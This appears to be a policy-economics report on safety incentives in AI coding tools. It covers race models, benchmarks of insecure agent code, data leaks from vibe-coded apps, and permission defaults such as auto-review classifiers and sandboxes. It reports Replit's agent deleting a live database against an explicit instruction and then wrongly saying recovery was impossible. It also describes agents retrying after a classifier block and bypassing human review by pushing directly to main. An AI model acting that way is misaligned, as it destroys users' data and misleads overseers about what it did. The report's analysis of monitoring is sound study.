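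Even a company with all the bargaining power may want to share revenue. If the specialist's costs are twice the generalist's, a specialist that could dictate the split would still give up a third of the revenue, because this pays the generalist to do work it can do more cheaply. When there are many specialists, some improve the technology, some stay out of the market, and some free-ride by selling it without improving it. An app builder that publishes what the model writes without checking it would be free-riding on safety.

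### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Suppose a regulator now requires the final product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and holds only the specialist responsible. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the same three researchers, shows that such a rule can lower safety, even though the companies already reach 0.5 without it.

With the equal split, the generalist can stop spending on safety altogether. The specialist must then reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. Reaching it costs 0.240 and the specialist's half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays for a tiny profit. The generalist earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. Without the rule, the generalist couldn't have raised its earnings this way, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25.

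In this example, any legal minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. A minimum of 0.49 reduces safety only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but lower minimums in this range reduce it more.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
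| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last rule makes both companies better off. Each would like to promise more safety work if the other did the same, but without a rule the specialist would break its promise once the generalist had done its part.

The table keeps the revenue split fixed. In the researchers' own worked example, the companies negotiate the split with the rule in mind. The generalist then takes about 88 percent of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49. The researchers also prove that, with costs of this form, for every split that gives both companies a share, there is some weak rule that backfires.

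The result may depend on when the companies agree on a price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a game where one provider invests first and then negotiates its fee with several competing firms. If the provider has done more of the safety work, the firms have less left to do and will pay more for access. Tsoy, however, attributes the difference mainly to the earlier paper's simple cost function and lack of downstream competition. Coding tools fall between the two games, because a provider publishes its token prices before toolmakers do their work but can set new ones with its next model.

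### When rivalry makes toolmakers spend more

In Tsoy's game, the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, through penalties or a damaged reputation. Safety work lowers that cost, and a firm with lower costs can take customers from its rivals, so the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With four firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), the formulas give each firm a gain from reducing accident costs that is three times the industry's total gain.

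Adding more firms eventually weakens each firm's incentive to spend on safety, because each has fewer sales to justify the expense. With eight firms instead of two, each gains less than half as much from reducing accident costs.

The provider may spend too little on safety because its work helps every firm, but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. It invests more if it charges a fixed fee and supplies usage at cost than if it earns a margin on every token, because the margin discourages use. Toolmakers mostly pay by the token, which is the worse arrangement for safety in this game.

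These results cover everyday failures, such as bad advice or toxic output, not catastrophes. They also depend on the firms paying for accidents. An app builder whose customers bear the losses has much less reason to invest in safety, however many rivals it has.

### Races between model providers

Competition can also reduce spending on the safety of the model itself if safety work delays a release. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is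 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or the team chooses full safety if that figure exceeds 1. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 1:

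| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. Information about rivals' progress also increases it, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks.

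Newer papers relax the assumption that each team chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two profit-seeking firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Both race if the risk of disaster is low, but hold back without any government rule if it is high enough. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that if news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Information helps in these games because a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too.

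*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs using illustrative numbers. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when they race, making every lab raise the share of its computing spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers that chance only to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on research lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent comes from a scenario, so only the comparison is informative. Gan also argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race because it adds audits but no speed limit.

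Competition can also delay a release. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, a firm may launch too early in order to get ahead of a rival, or wait to learn from the rival's mistakes. Early launches become more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

These models of competition fit the development of very powerful AI better than the sale of coding tools. According to a critique of the race metaphor published in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, AI competition has no finish line, and AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover ahead. Developers' favourite coding tools have changed within months, so a provider that delays a release for testing may lose some sales without losing the market. But a provider that has fallen behind may be tempted to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised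 AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

### When markets reward safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this is because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. They argue that the same forces act on AI companies, but more weakly.

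A market rewards safety if buyers can judge it, prefer safer products and can switch sellers. It works less well if neither the buyer nor the seller can measure the risk, or if the harm falls on someone else. A bank buying a coding agent comes fairly close to meeting the first set of conditions, since it has security staff and a lot to lose. A gym owner who makes an app with an app builder can't read the code, and much of the harm from a leak falls on the gym's members, who didn't choose the builder. The victims of a fake banking site made with the same builder aren't customers at all, so neither the builder nor the model provider loses a sale when they are harmed.

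Askell and colleagues rely on argument and give no data on how many customers leave after a failure. They also warn against waiting for failures to inform buyers when the damage can't be undone.

### Secure applications that nobody can recognise

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how hidden quality can ruin a market. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they pay the same for both, and owners of good cars stop selling. Unlike the owner of a used car, an app builder chooses the quality of what it sells.

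Suppose an ordinary build of the gym's site costs the builder $10 a month and is worth $12 to the owner, while a secure build costs $12 and is worth $17. If the owner could tell that a build was secure, competing builders would offer it at about $12 and the owner would gain $5. If the owner can't tell, a builder that spends the extra $2 can't charge more for its site. Builders therefore supply the ordinary version for $10, and the owner gains $2 a month, $3 less than with the secure build.

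Charging more doesn't solve the problem, because a careless builder can charge more too. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) shows that a price can reveal good quality only if it is high enough to stop sellers of poor quality from copying it. At that price, some buyers refuse to pay, so sales that would have helped both sides don't happen.

**Certification** can work if it costs less than $3 a month per site, but the test has to be strict. If owners pay the full $5 extra for a certified site, an honest builder gains $3 before the fee. A careless one gains $5 whenever its site passes, so honesty is more profitable only if the test catches more than 40 percent of insecure sites. Competition makes a stricter test necessary. With a $1 fee, it would push the extra price down to $3, just enough to cover security and the fee. Cheating would then be profitable unless the test caught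 at least two-thirds of insecure sites. The certificate must also cover each application a customer builds. Most coding agents have passed the SOC 2 audit, but that examines only the company's own controls.

**Liability** works even if the owner can't recognise a secure build. If the $5 is the average loss that a secure build prevents, a builder that has to pay at least 40 percent of such losses will spend the $2. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the builder's share has to be at least 80 percent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to makers of defective software. But liability for builders alone could repeat the backfiring problem. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a rule that leaves any party without exposure gives that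 party a reason to underinvest.

**Reputation** gives a builder a reason to supply the security it promised only if the builder has profits to lose. Suppose owners trust a builder and pay $14 for a secure site, which leaves it a profit of $2 a month. If it secretly supplied the ordinary version, it would earn $4 a month until the owner found out and left. If 5 percent of customers leave each month for other reasons, honesty is more profitable only if the monthly chance of discovery is above about 5 percent. If competition cuts the honest profit to 50 cents and cheating still adds $2, the chance has to be above about 20 percent. A builder with hardly any margin after paying for tokens therefore has little reason to protect its reputation, so commoditisation can weaken customers' security even as it lowers their prices.

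Publishing information about quality is another remedy, but people don't always use it well. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand decisions to AI systems of varying quality. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. When they saw both, they avoided the bad systems but handed over only about 58 percent of decisions, although the good systems were right 90 percent of the time. The experiment disclosed accuracy scores, and security is harder to express as one number.

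Erlei and colleagues also review evidence from other markets. Restaurants improved their hygiene when they had to display their grades, but public report cards in health care led some providers to select their patients. A builder could similarly tune its applications to pass a published security scan while leaving other flaws in place.

### Predictions that evidence can check

| Idea | Prediction | Evidence against it |
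|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | Builders improve visible features faster than hidden security | Hidden flaws become rare without outside checks |
| Informed buyers | Stronger protections appear first on plans for large companies | Free plans get the same protections at the same time |
| Reputation | A publicised incident reduces sign-ups, and the seller then spends more on security | Sales and spending stay the same |
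| Thin margins | Sellers with low margins check less | They check as much as profitable rivals |
| Rivalry between toolmakers | Toolmakers that pay for accidents spend more when they have close rivals | Those without close rivals spend as much |
| Race | Providers shorten testing when a rival is ahead | Testing time doesn't depend on rivals' releases |
| Backfiring | After a weak rule for toolmakers alone, providers do less safety work | Providers' work stays the same or grows |

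Competition for large customers could raise safety for all of an app builder's customers. Once the builder has written a security scanner to win a bank's business, running it on a small gym's site costs little. But the builder may prefer to keep the scanner for its expensive plans, so that customers have a reason to upgrade. Whether it includes the scanner in its cheaper plans would show which consideration matters more.

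Customers can leave a coding agent more easily than an app builder, so incidents should give companies that make coding agents a stronger reason to spend on safety. After a serious flaw, a coding agent should quickly lose work from existing customers, while an app builder should mainly attract fewer new ones. If app builders keep growing after widely reported incidents, buyers either don't hear about the incidents or don't expect the flaws to affect their own applications.

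## Security tests and incidents in AI-built software

Several app builders have had widely reported security failures since the spring of 2025, so there is some evidence on whether customers left and whether the companies took more care afterwards. In many of these cases, an agent wrote a program that did what the customer asked but failed to protect the data. Researchers have measured how often agents do this.

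### Programs that work and programs that are secure

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six agents 450 programming tasks based on 150 real security flaws. For each task, they removed the faulty function, file or large piece of the program and asked the agent to write it again. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

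The agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and resisted the attack, at 25.1 percent, and Kimi K3 had the lowest, at 16.4 percent. Roughly three quarters of the working programs were vulnerable.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the test on four of the models with one extra sentence that asked for secure code.

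| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

The reminder made the code from three of the four models much more secure and hardly affected whether it worked. An app builder could add a similar sentence to every request at almost no cost, and some may already do so. Even with the reminder, every model failed to produce secure, working code for more than half of the tasks.

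The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, where 34.3 percent of attempts were both working and secure. They did worst when the program had to withhold information, where only one of 144 attempts succeeded and the reminder made little difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents include a protection when it is part of writing good code, but miss one that depends on a policy nobody has stated. For example, a gym owner who asks for a booking page is unlikely to add that members must not see each other's records.

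An agent's own tests can miss security flaws. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports files. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a bug, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the service worked. But it failed all four security tests because it had used a standard component in a mode that trusts whatever a user uploads. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe mode.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary code, because every task contains a known trap and the researchers favoured difficult tasks. The test also can't show that agents are worse than people, since human developers presumably wrote most of the original code, all of which was vulnerable. Nobody reviewed the agents' work, as a professional team normally would. Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the research and its model helped to write the tests, but Qwen's middling score doesn't suggest that it gained an advantage.

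The models often missed different flaws. At least one of the six produced a secure, working program for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for Fable 5 alone. Independent toolmakers could sell a tool that has one provider's model review code written by another's, which a single model provider couldn't easily match. But the experiment didn't test whether a model would notice another's mistakes, and all six failed on the other 252 tasks.

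### Have better models closed the gap?

Earlier tests found the same problem in weaker models. In BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues published in February 2025, models wrote complete server programs for 392 tasks. According to *MACGen* (2026), the researchers checked security by running expert-written attacks against the finished programs. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62 percent of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. In December 2025, Zhao and colleagues published SusVibes, with nearly 200 tasks from real projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet completed 61 percent of them, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were also secure.

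Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found flaws in about 45 percent of their code. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also credits Veracode with finding that AI-generated code has 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities as human-written code. That number probably comes from elsewhere, because Veracode's test had no human-written programs for comparison.

In SusVibes, the share of solutions that worked was about 50 percentage points higher than the share that both worked and were secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol in the 2026 test, the difference was 64 points. The tasks differ too much to conclude that the gap has widened, but there is no sign that it has closed. Agents have become much better at producing working code, but most of the working code they produced in these tests is still vulnerable.

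The 2026 results also suggest that a model can get better at writing working code without getting better at writing secure code. Kimi K3 completed about 90 percent of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 73.6 percent, yet DeepSeek's model produced slightly more programs that both worked and were secure. Wu and colleagues think this may be because developers train agents to pass tests of whether code works. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models may do better.

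### Scans of published applications

Benchmarks use tasks chosen by researchers, so security companies have also examined applications that people have published. Many of these store their data on Supabase, a database host. A visitor's browser contacts the database directly, and access rules determine which records it can read. If the rules are missing or too broad, the site looks normal but strangers can read everyone's data.

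Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, ran the most detailed recent scan with the newspaper Handelsblatt. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes the method. Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who hadn't logged in, and 7,403 of those included email addresses. The exposed data included more than 200,000 chat messages from one forum and over 1,000 records with passport numbers.

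Many sites show database records to the public on purpose, and some of the email addresses were public contacts or test data. So at most 7,403 projects leaked addresses in the records Crissy Field retrieved. Applications in a web archive may also differ from other applications. Crissy Field sells security reviews, so it benefits from alarming results.

Other scans used different samples and looked for different things.

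| Who scanned, and when | What they examined | What they found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, spring 2025 | 1,645 Lovable apps | 170 with databases open to strangers | 10% |
| xyborg, January 2026 | 20,052 newly launched sites of all kinds | 2,217 with exposed keys or data | 11% |
| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public pages and apps made with four companies' tools | About 5,000 with sensitive company data | 1% |
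| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites of all kinds that use Supabase | 16,326 with data open to strangers | 5% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 7,403 that sent records with email addresses | 21% |

The developer xyborg described the January scan on the forum Hacker News. UpGuard's results come from *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, the website of Abbi Labs, which sells such monitoring.

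None of these scans compared AI-built applications with similar hand-written ones. UpGuard's sample comes closest because it includes sites of every kind. Its rate of 5 percent is well below Crissy Field's 21 percent, but the two are hard to compare because UpGuard checked each site for only one commonly named table, while Crissy Field counted any record with an email address. The scans found thousands of AI-built applications that expose data, but it is unclear how many of their owners would have made the same mistake without AI.

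Evidence from code repositories points to a similar cause. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines "vibe-coded" projects, whose makers describe what they want and leave the code to an AI. Broken access control was the most common kind of flaw, affecting 64 percent of the applications. Small applications averaged 2.13 vulnerabilities each and the largest averaged 12.38, but the small ones had about four times as many per line of code.

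### The failures of 2025

Matt Palmer, who scanned Lovable's applications in 2025, worked for its competitor Replit. He reported the missing access rules to Lovable in March. In April, Lovable added a security scan that checked whether a database had access rules, but not whether the rules worked.

The flaw entered a public register of software vulnerabilities on 30 May, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to the entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), strangers could read and change data in the affected sites. The entry also includes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Most customers couldn't read the code, so many had probably never heard of the rules they were responsible for.

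Two months after the Lovable disclosure, Replit's agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The agent reported that the data couldn't be recovered, which was wrong. It was able to delete the database because it had permission to change it, and a written instruction didn't remove that permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began separating the development database from the one customers use.

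Also in July, the security company Wiz found a flaw in Base44's sign-up system that let outsiders create accounts in applications that were supposed to be private. Wix, Base44's owner, fixed it within a day of Wiz's report and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The flaw put every application at risk because they all depended on the same system, which also meant that Wix could protect them all with a single fix. Lovable's missing access rules were harder to correct because each application had its own rules.

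### Larger exposures in 2026

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was a much larger single case. Its founder said he hadn't written any of the code. According to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), Wiz found that a misconfigured Supabase database let anyone read and change everything on the site. The database held 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords, along with 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents.

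In April 2026, reports described a flaw in Lovable's own platform that exposed customers' projects. A researcher had reportedly told Lovable about it in March, through a service for reporting flaws, but older projects remained exposed for weeks, according to SQ Magazine's *Lovable API flaw exposes user project data*. The security guide Borecraft (2026) warns that customers' chat histories may be more sensitive than their code, because people paste passwords and test data into them. It also says free users could not make their projects private. Both sources are minor, so the details are uncertain, but this failure is harder to blame on customers than the one in 2025 because they can't repair Lovable's platform.

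Red Access published its findings in May. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) names Lovable, Base44, Replit and the hosting company Netlify as the sources of the exposed applications. Some of the tools made applications public by default. Red Access also found fake sites on Lovable's domain that imitated companies such as Bank of America and FedEx. Netlify did not reply to questions from Wired. The other three companies objected that Red Access had given them too little information or time to respond, but did not deny that the applications were public, according to Index.vn's *Vibe coding crisis about 5000 AI generated apps expose data online*.

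Model providers' own products have had similar problems. In November, the security company Claroc tested 37,571 published web applications that people had made with Grok. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) reports that 94.7 percent opened without a login. Most were harmless games, calculators and advertising pages. About one in ten contained internal or personal information, and Claroc rated about 2 percent as serious. The serious cases included a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees and an intensive care patient's laboratory results.

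The 94.7 percent is a share of the published applications Claroc could find, not of all applications made with Grok. But in the account Claroc used, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. According to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), SpaceX replied that applications stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". SpaceX evidently considered the private setting safer for its own staff. Even so, 24 of the open applications came from employees of SpaceX's AI division and X. These went offline after Claroc's report, but by 12 November there was no public information about what would happen to the other open applications.

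### Who repaired what

The companies responded fastest when the fault was clearly theirs and one change could fix it. Wix took a day and Replit took a few days. Lovable's April 2026 exposure was an exception. The flaw was in its own platform, but older projects reportedly stayed exposed for weeks.

When the fault lay in customers' applications, Lovable added checks but left the responsibility with the customer. By late 2025, its scan could also repair some of the problems it found, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025). By November 2026, Lovable automatically ran a quick scan for missing access rules whenever a customer published an application, but customers had to start the more thorough scan themselves. Lovable states in its documentation that the scans can't guarantee security and that users must make sure their applications are secure enough for their purpose. In response to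 Crissy Field's findings, Lovable said the whole industry has this problem.

That is true, but Lovable is better placed to solve it than a gym owner is. Running the thorough scan automatically would use more of Lovable's computing time and slow down publishing. Customers would notice the delay at once, but most would not see the benefit, which is the hidden-quality problem from the previous section.

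On 30 October 2026, Supabase stopped opening new tables to its public data connection by default, so developers must now choose to open them. The change can protect customers of several competing builders at once, and no builder loses customers to a less careful rival by accepting it. Existing tables kept their old access, so the change did not secure applications that already exposed data.

### Did customers leave, and did rivals compete on security?

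Lovable's annualised revenue kept growing through all of this, from $200 million in November 2025 to $600 million in September 2026. *We're way past vibes* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that put it at $400 million in March 2026, so it grew by about $50 million a month before the April exposure and about $33 million a month afterwards.

The slowdown could mean that some potential customers stayed away, but it could also reflect competition from Google, which added a database and user accounts to its app builder in March, or imprecise revenue figures, which are round numbers from announcements. Even if the incidents caused the whole slowdown, Lovable added $200 million of annualised revenue in six months. Base44 also grew quickly after its flaw became public, though neither company's revenue shows how many existing customers cancelled.

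Customers may have stayed because they didn't hear about the incidents or didn't think their own applications were at risk. Many were probably right not to worry, since a prototype with invented data has little to leak. Others had live applications that were hard to move, and moving might not have made them safer, since competing builders had also had failures.

Large customers seem to have had more influence. In August 2026, Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that comes with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, describes the certificate as aimed at companies' purchasing departments. It is for Lovable's platform, so members of a gym that built its site with Lovable can't tell from it whether the site protects their records.

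In September, Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, answered critics who consider software made by non-engineers a security risk by saying "We're way past vibes". A week later, its technology chief, Fabian Hedin, said security teams were right to worry about all the new code, as Constantin reports, and that Lovable helps companies decide who may edit each application, because anyone who can edit an application indirectly gains access to its data. He also acknowledged that older no-code tools, which assemble applications from ready-made parts, allowed more predictable safeguards.

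These measures suggest that security has become a selling point for builders that want corporate contracts. Builders show less sign of competing on security for individuals and small businesses. Crissy Field's sample runs to September 2026, well over a year after Lovable learned of the missing rules, and still contains thousands of projects that appear to expose data. Independent companies such as Abbi Labs now sell security checks for applications made with Lovable, Bolt, v0 and Replit, but the people who most need a check are unlikely to know that anything is wrong.

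## Product defaults on permissions, data use and visibility

A default is the setting a product has before the user changes anything. People who can't tell whether their application is secure rarely look for a safer setting. The seller's defaults therefore largely determine what an agent may do on its own, whether a customer's code is used to train a model, and who can see a new project.

Defaults also affect how fast a product feels. An agent that asks permission for each step of adding a login page might stop before creating the page, before changing the list of addresses and before running the tests. A developer who went to lunch would come back to find the first question unanswered, while a rival agent that asked less would have finished the work.

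*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the scale of permission requests with OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 need access beyond the sandbox. If each permission prompt takes ten seconds to answer, a developer spends two hours on them. When a second model reviews the requests instead, only three reach the developer. Customers notice the time they spend answering prompts, but they rarely learn which of the 720 actions a careful reviewer would have stopped.

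### What the agents do without asking

The table shows the defaults for a new user working on their own computer, according to Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, September 2026 | Cursor, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits in the project folder | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Ordinary commands | A second model reviews most of them | Run in the sandbox | Run in the sandbox where possible |
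| Sandbox | Optional | On | On for commands |
| Internet access for commands | A second model reviews most requests | The user must approve | Open to a preset list of sites |
| Who reviews riskier actions | A second model | The user | A second model |

All three would create the login page without asking. Codex would then run the tests inside its sandbox, and Cursor would do the same if the tests worked there. Claude Code would send the command to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow it. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the contents of files and web pages, so hostile instructions hidden there can't reach it directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

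The operating system enforces a sandbox, so it limits the damage even when the agent makes a mistake. A classifier can consider context, such as whether the user asked to delete a file, but it can also be wrong. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* list the belief that the sandbox is on by default as a common misunderstanding of agents.

Claude Code's classifier also treats instructions such as "don't push" as limits, which might have helped the Replit customer whose agent deleted a database after he told it to make no more changes. But Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules, so a limit can be lost if the tool shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it.

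### From asking every time to automatic review

In June 2025, Codex started in a mode that showed each proposed edit and command and waited for approval, according to OpenAI's help page. By October, every session started in a sandbox (OpenAI, 2025). Codex could only read files until the user marked a project as trusted. After that, it could edit files and run commands inside the project, and asked for approval only to act beyond those limits. Cursor still required approval for every terminal command in October.

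Claude Code required approval for every file edit and command until 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a classifier in March that Team customers could use instead. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April, and Cursor released a feature also called Auto-review in May.

Cursor immediately made its version the recommended default, a week after it stopped letting new users choose "Ask Every Time". Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans from 14 August. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code, although organisations using Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still started in manual mode.

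Codex changed less. In September, its starting mode still sent permission requests to the user, and desktop app users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. OpenAI did retire a stricter option on 20 August. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), that option asked the user before running any command that changed something, even inside the sandbox.

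Cursor's security page still said in September that terminal commands need approval by default. This may describe older accounts, because Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the new default applied only to new users.

A Cursor customer complained in Boudreaux's *Run mode not respected* that the prompt for approving a single command now included a pre-ticked box that turned on Auto-review for all later work. Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" but accepted that the consent wasn't clear enough. Claude Code asks some existing users once whether they want to switch, and keeps their old setting if they decline.

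### How people answer prompts

The companies defend these changes with evidence that people stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 percent of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they seem to pay attention when a question is worth answering.

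Many users also avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. About half of terminal users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, so it could do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI staff.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

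The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but people would have been asked about every command. Each extra prompt also seems to make later ones less useful, since testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The results also leave out the harmless commands that auto mode blocks. The results support the new default for an average user, but someone who reads every command may be safer in manual mode.

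Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

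The new AI reviewers rarely interrupt users. OpenAI's approves about 99 percent of requests. Cursor's blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats involve at least one interruption. In OpenAI's illustration, however, the sandbox handled 9,280 of the 10,000 actions without the reviewer. A company could therefore remove most prompts without using a model to judge risk, provided customers accept the sandbox's limits.

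Anthropic says Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Some of the difference may be because the busiest developers switched first.

Fewer permission prompts matter more because people don't always review the finished code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that public projects merged 91.5 percent of Claude Code's pull requests, 87.1 percent of Codex's and 66.4 percent of Cursor's, but warns that a high figure can mean agents merge their own work. Claude Code's classifier blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. By default, though, it lets the agent bypass pull requests by pushing directly to a project's main branch, unless the project has its own rule against direct pushes.

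### Whose code trains the models

The record of a coding session is valuable to a company that trains models, and some defaults now let the seller use it.

| Product and plan | Default | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer accounts | Training unless the user refuses | October 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Training unless the user opts out | April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | No training | April 2026 |
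| Codex, Business plan | No training | 2026 |
| Cursor, individual accounts | The user chooses at sign-up | July 2026 |

Anthropic (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether it could train its models on their new chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, Anthropic could keep the data for five years. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) describes this as an opt-out and says the usual deletion period was 30 days.

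GitHub had said that it didn't train on data from any plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026). In March 2026, it announced a new policy that lets it train on code Copilot processes while someone is working, though not on private projects merely because it stores them. People who had already opted out of data collection remain opted out. GitHub said that training on Microsoft employees' sessions had led people to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. It may share the data with Microsoft, but not with the outside companies whose models run in Copilot.

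Cursor users can easily allow training on their data by accident when they sign up, as Martisiute (2026) admits to doing in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*. If a user turns Privacy Mode off, Cursor can train its models on the user's code, prompts and editing actions, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. This data became more valuable once SpaceX owned Cursor. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that a July 2026 revision added SpaceX's AI division to the list of providers whose data policies users should check.

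Requests pass through Cursor's servers even when developers use their own API keys. In August, OpenAI suggested using such keys as a workaround. This would have kept its models available in Cursor, but Cursor, a SpaceX subsidiary, would still have received the prompts and answers. Privacy Mode would have stopped Cursor from training on them.

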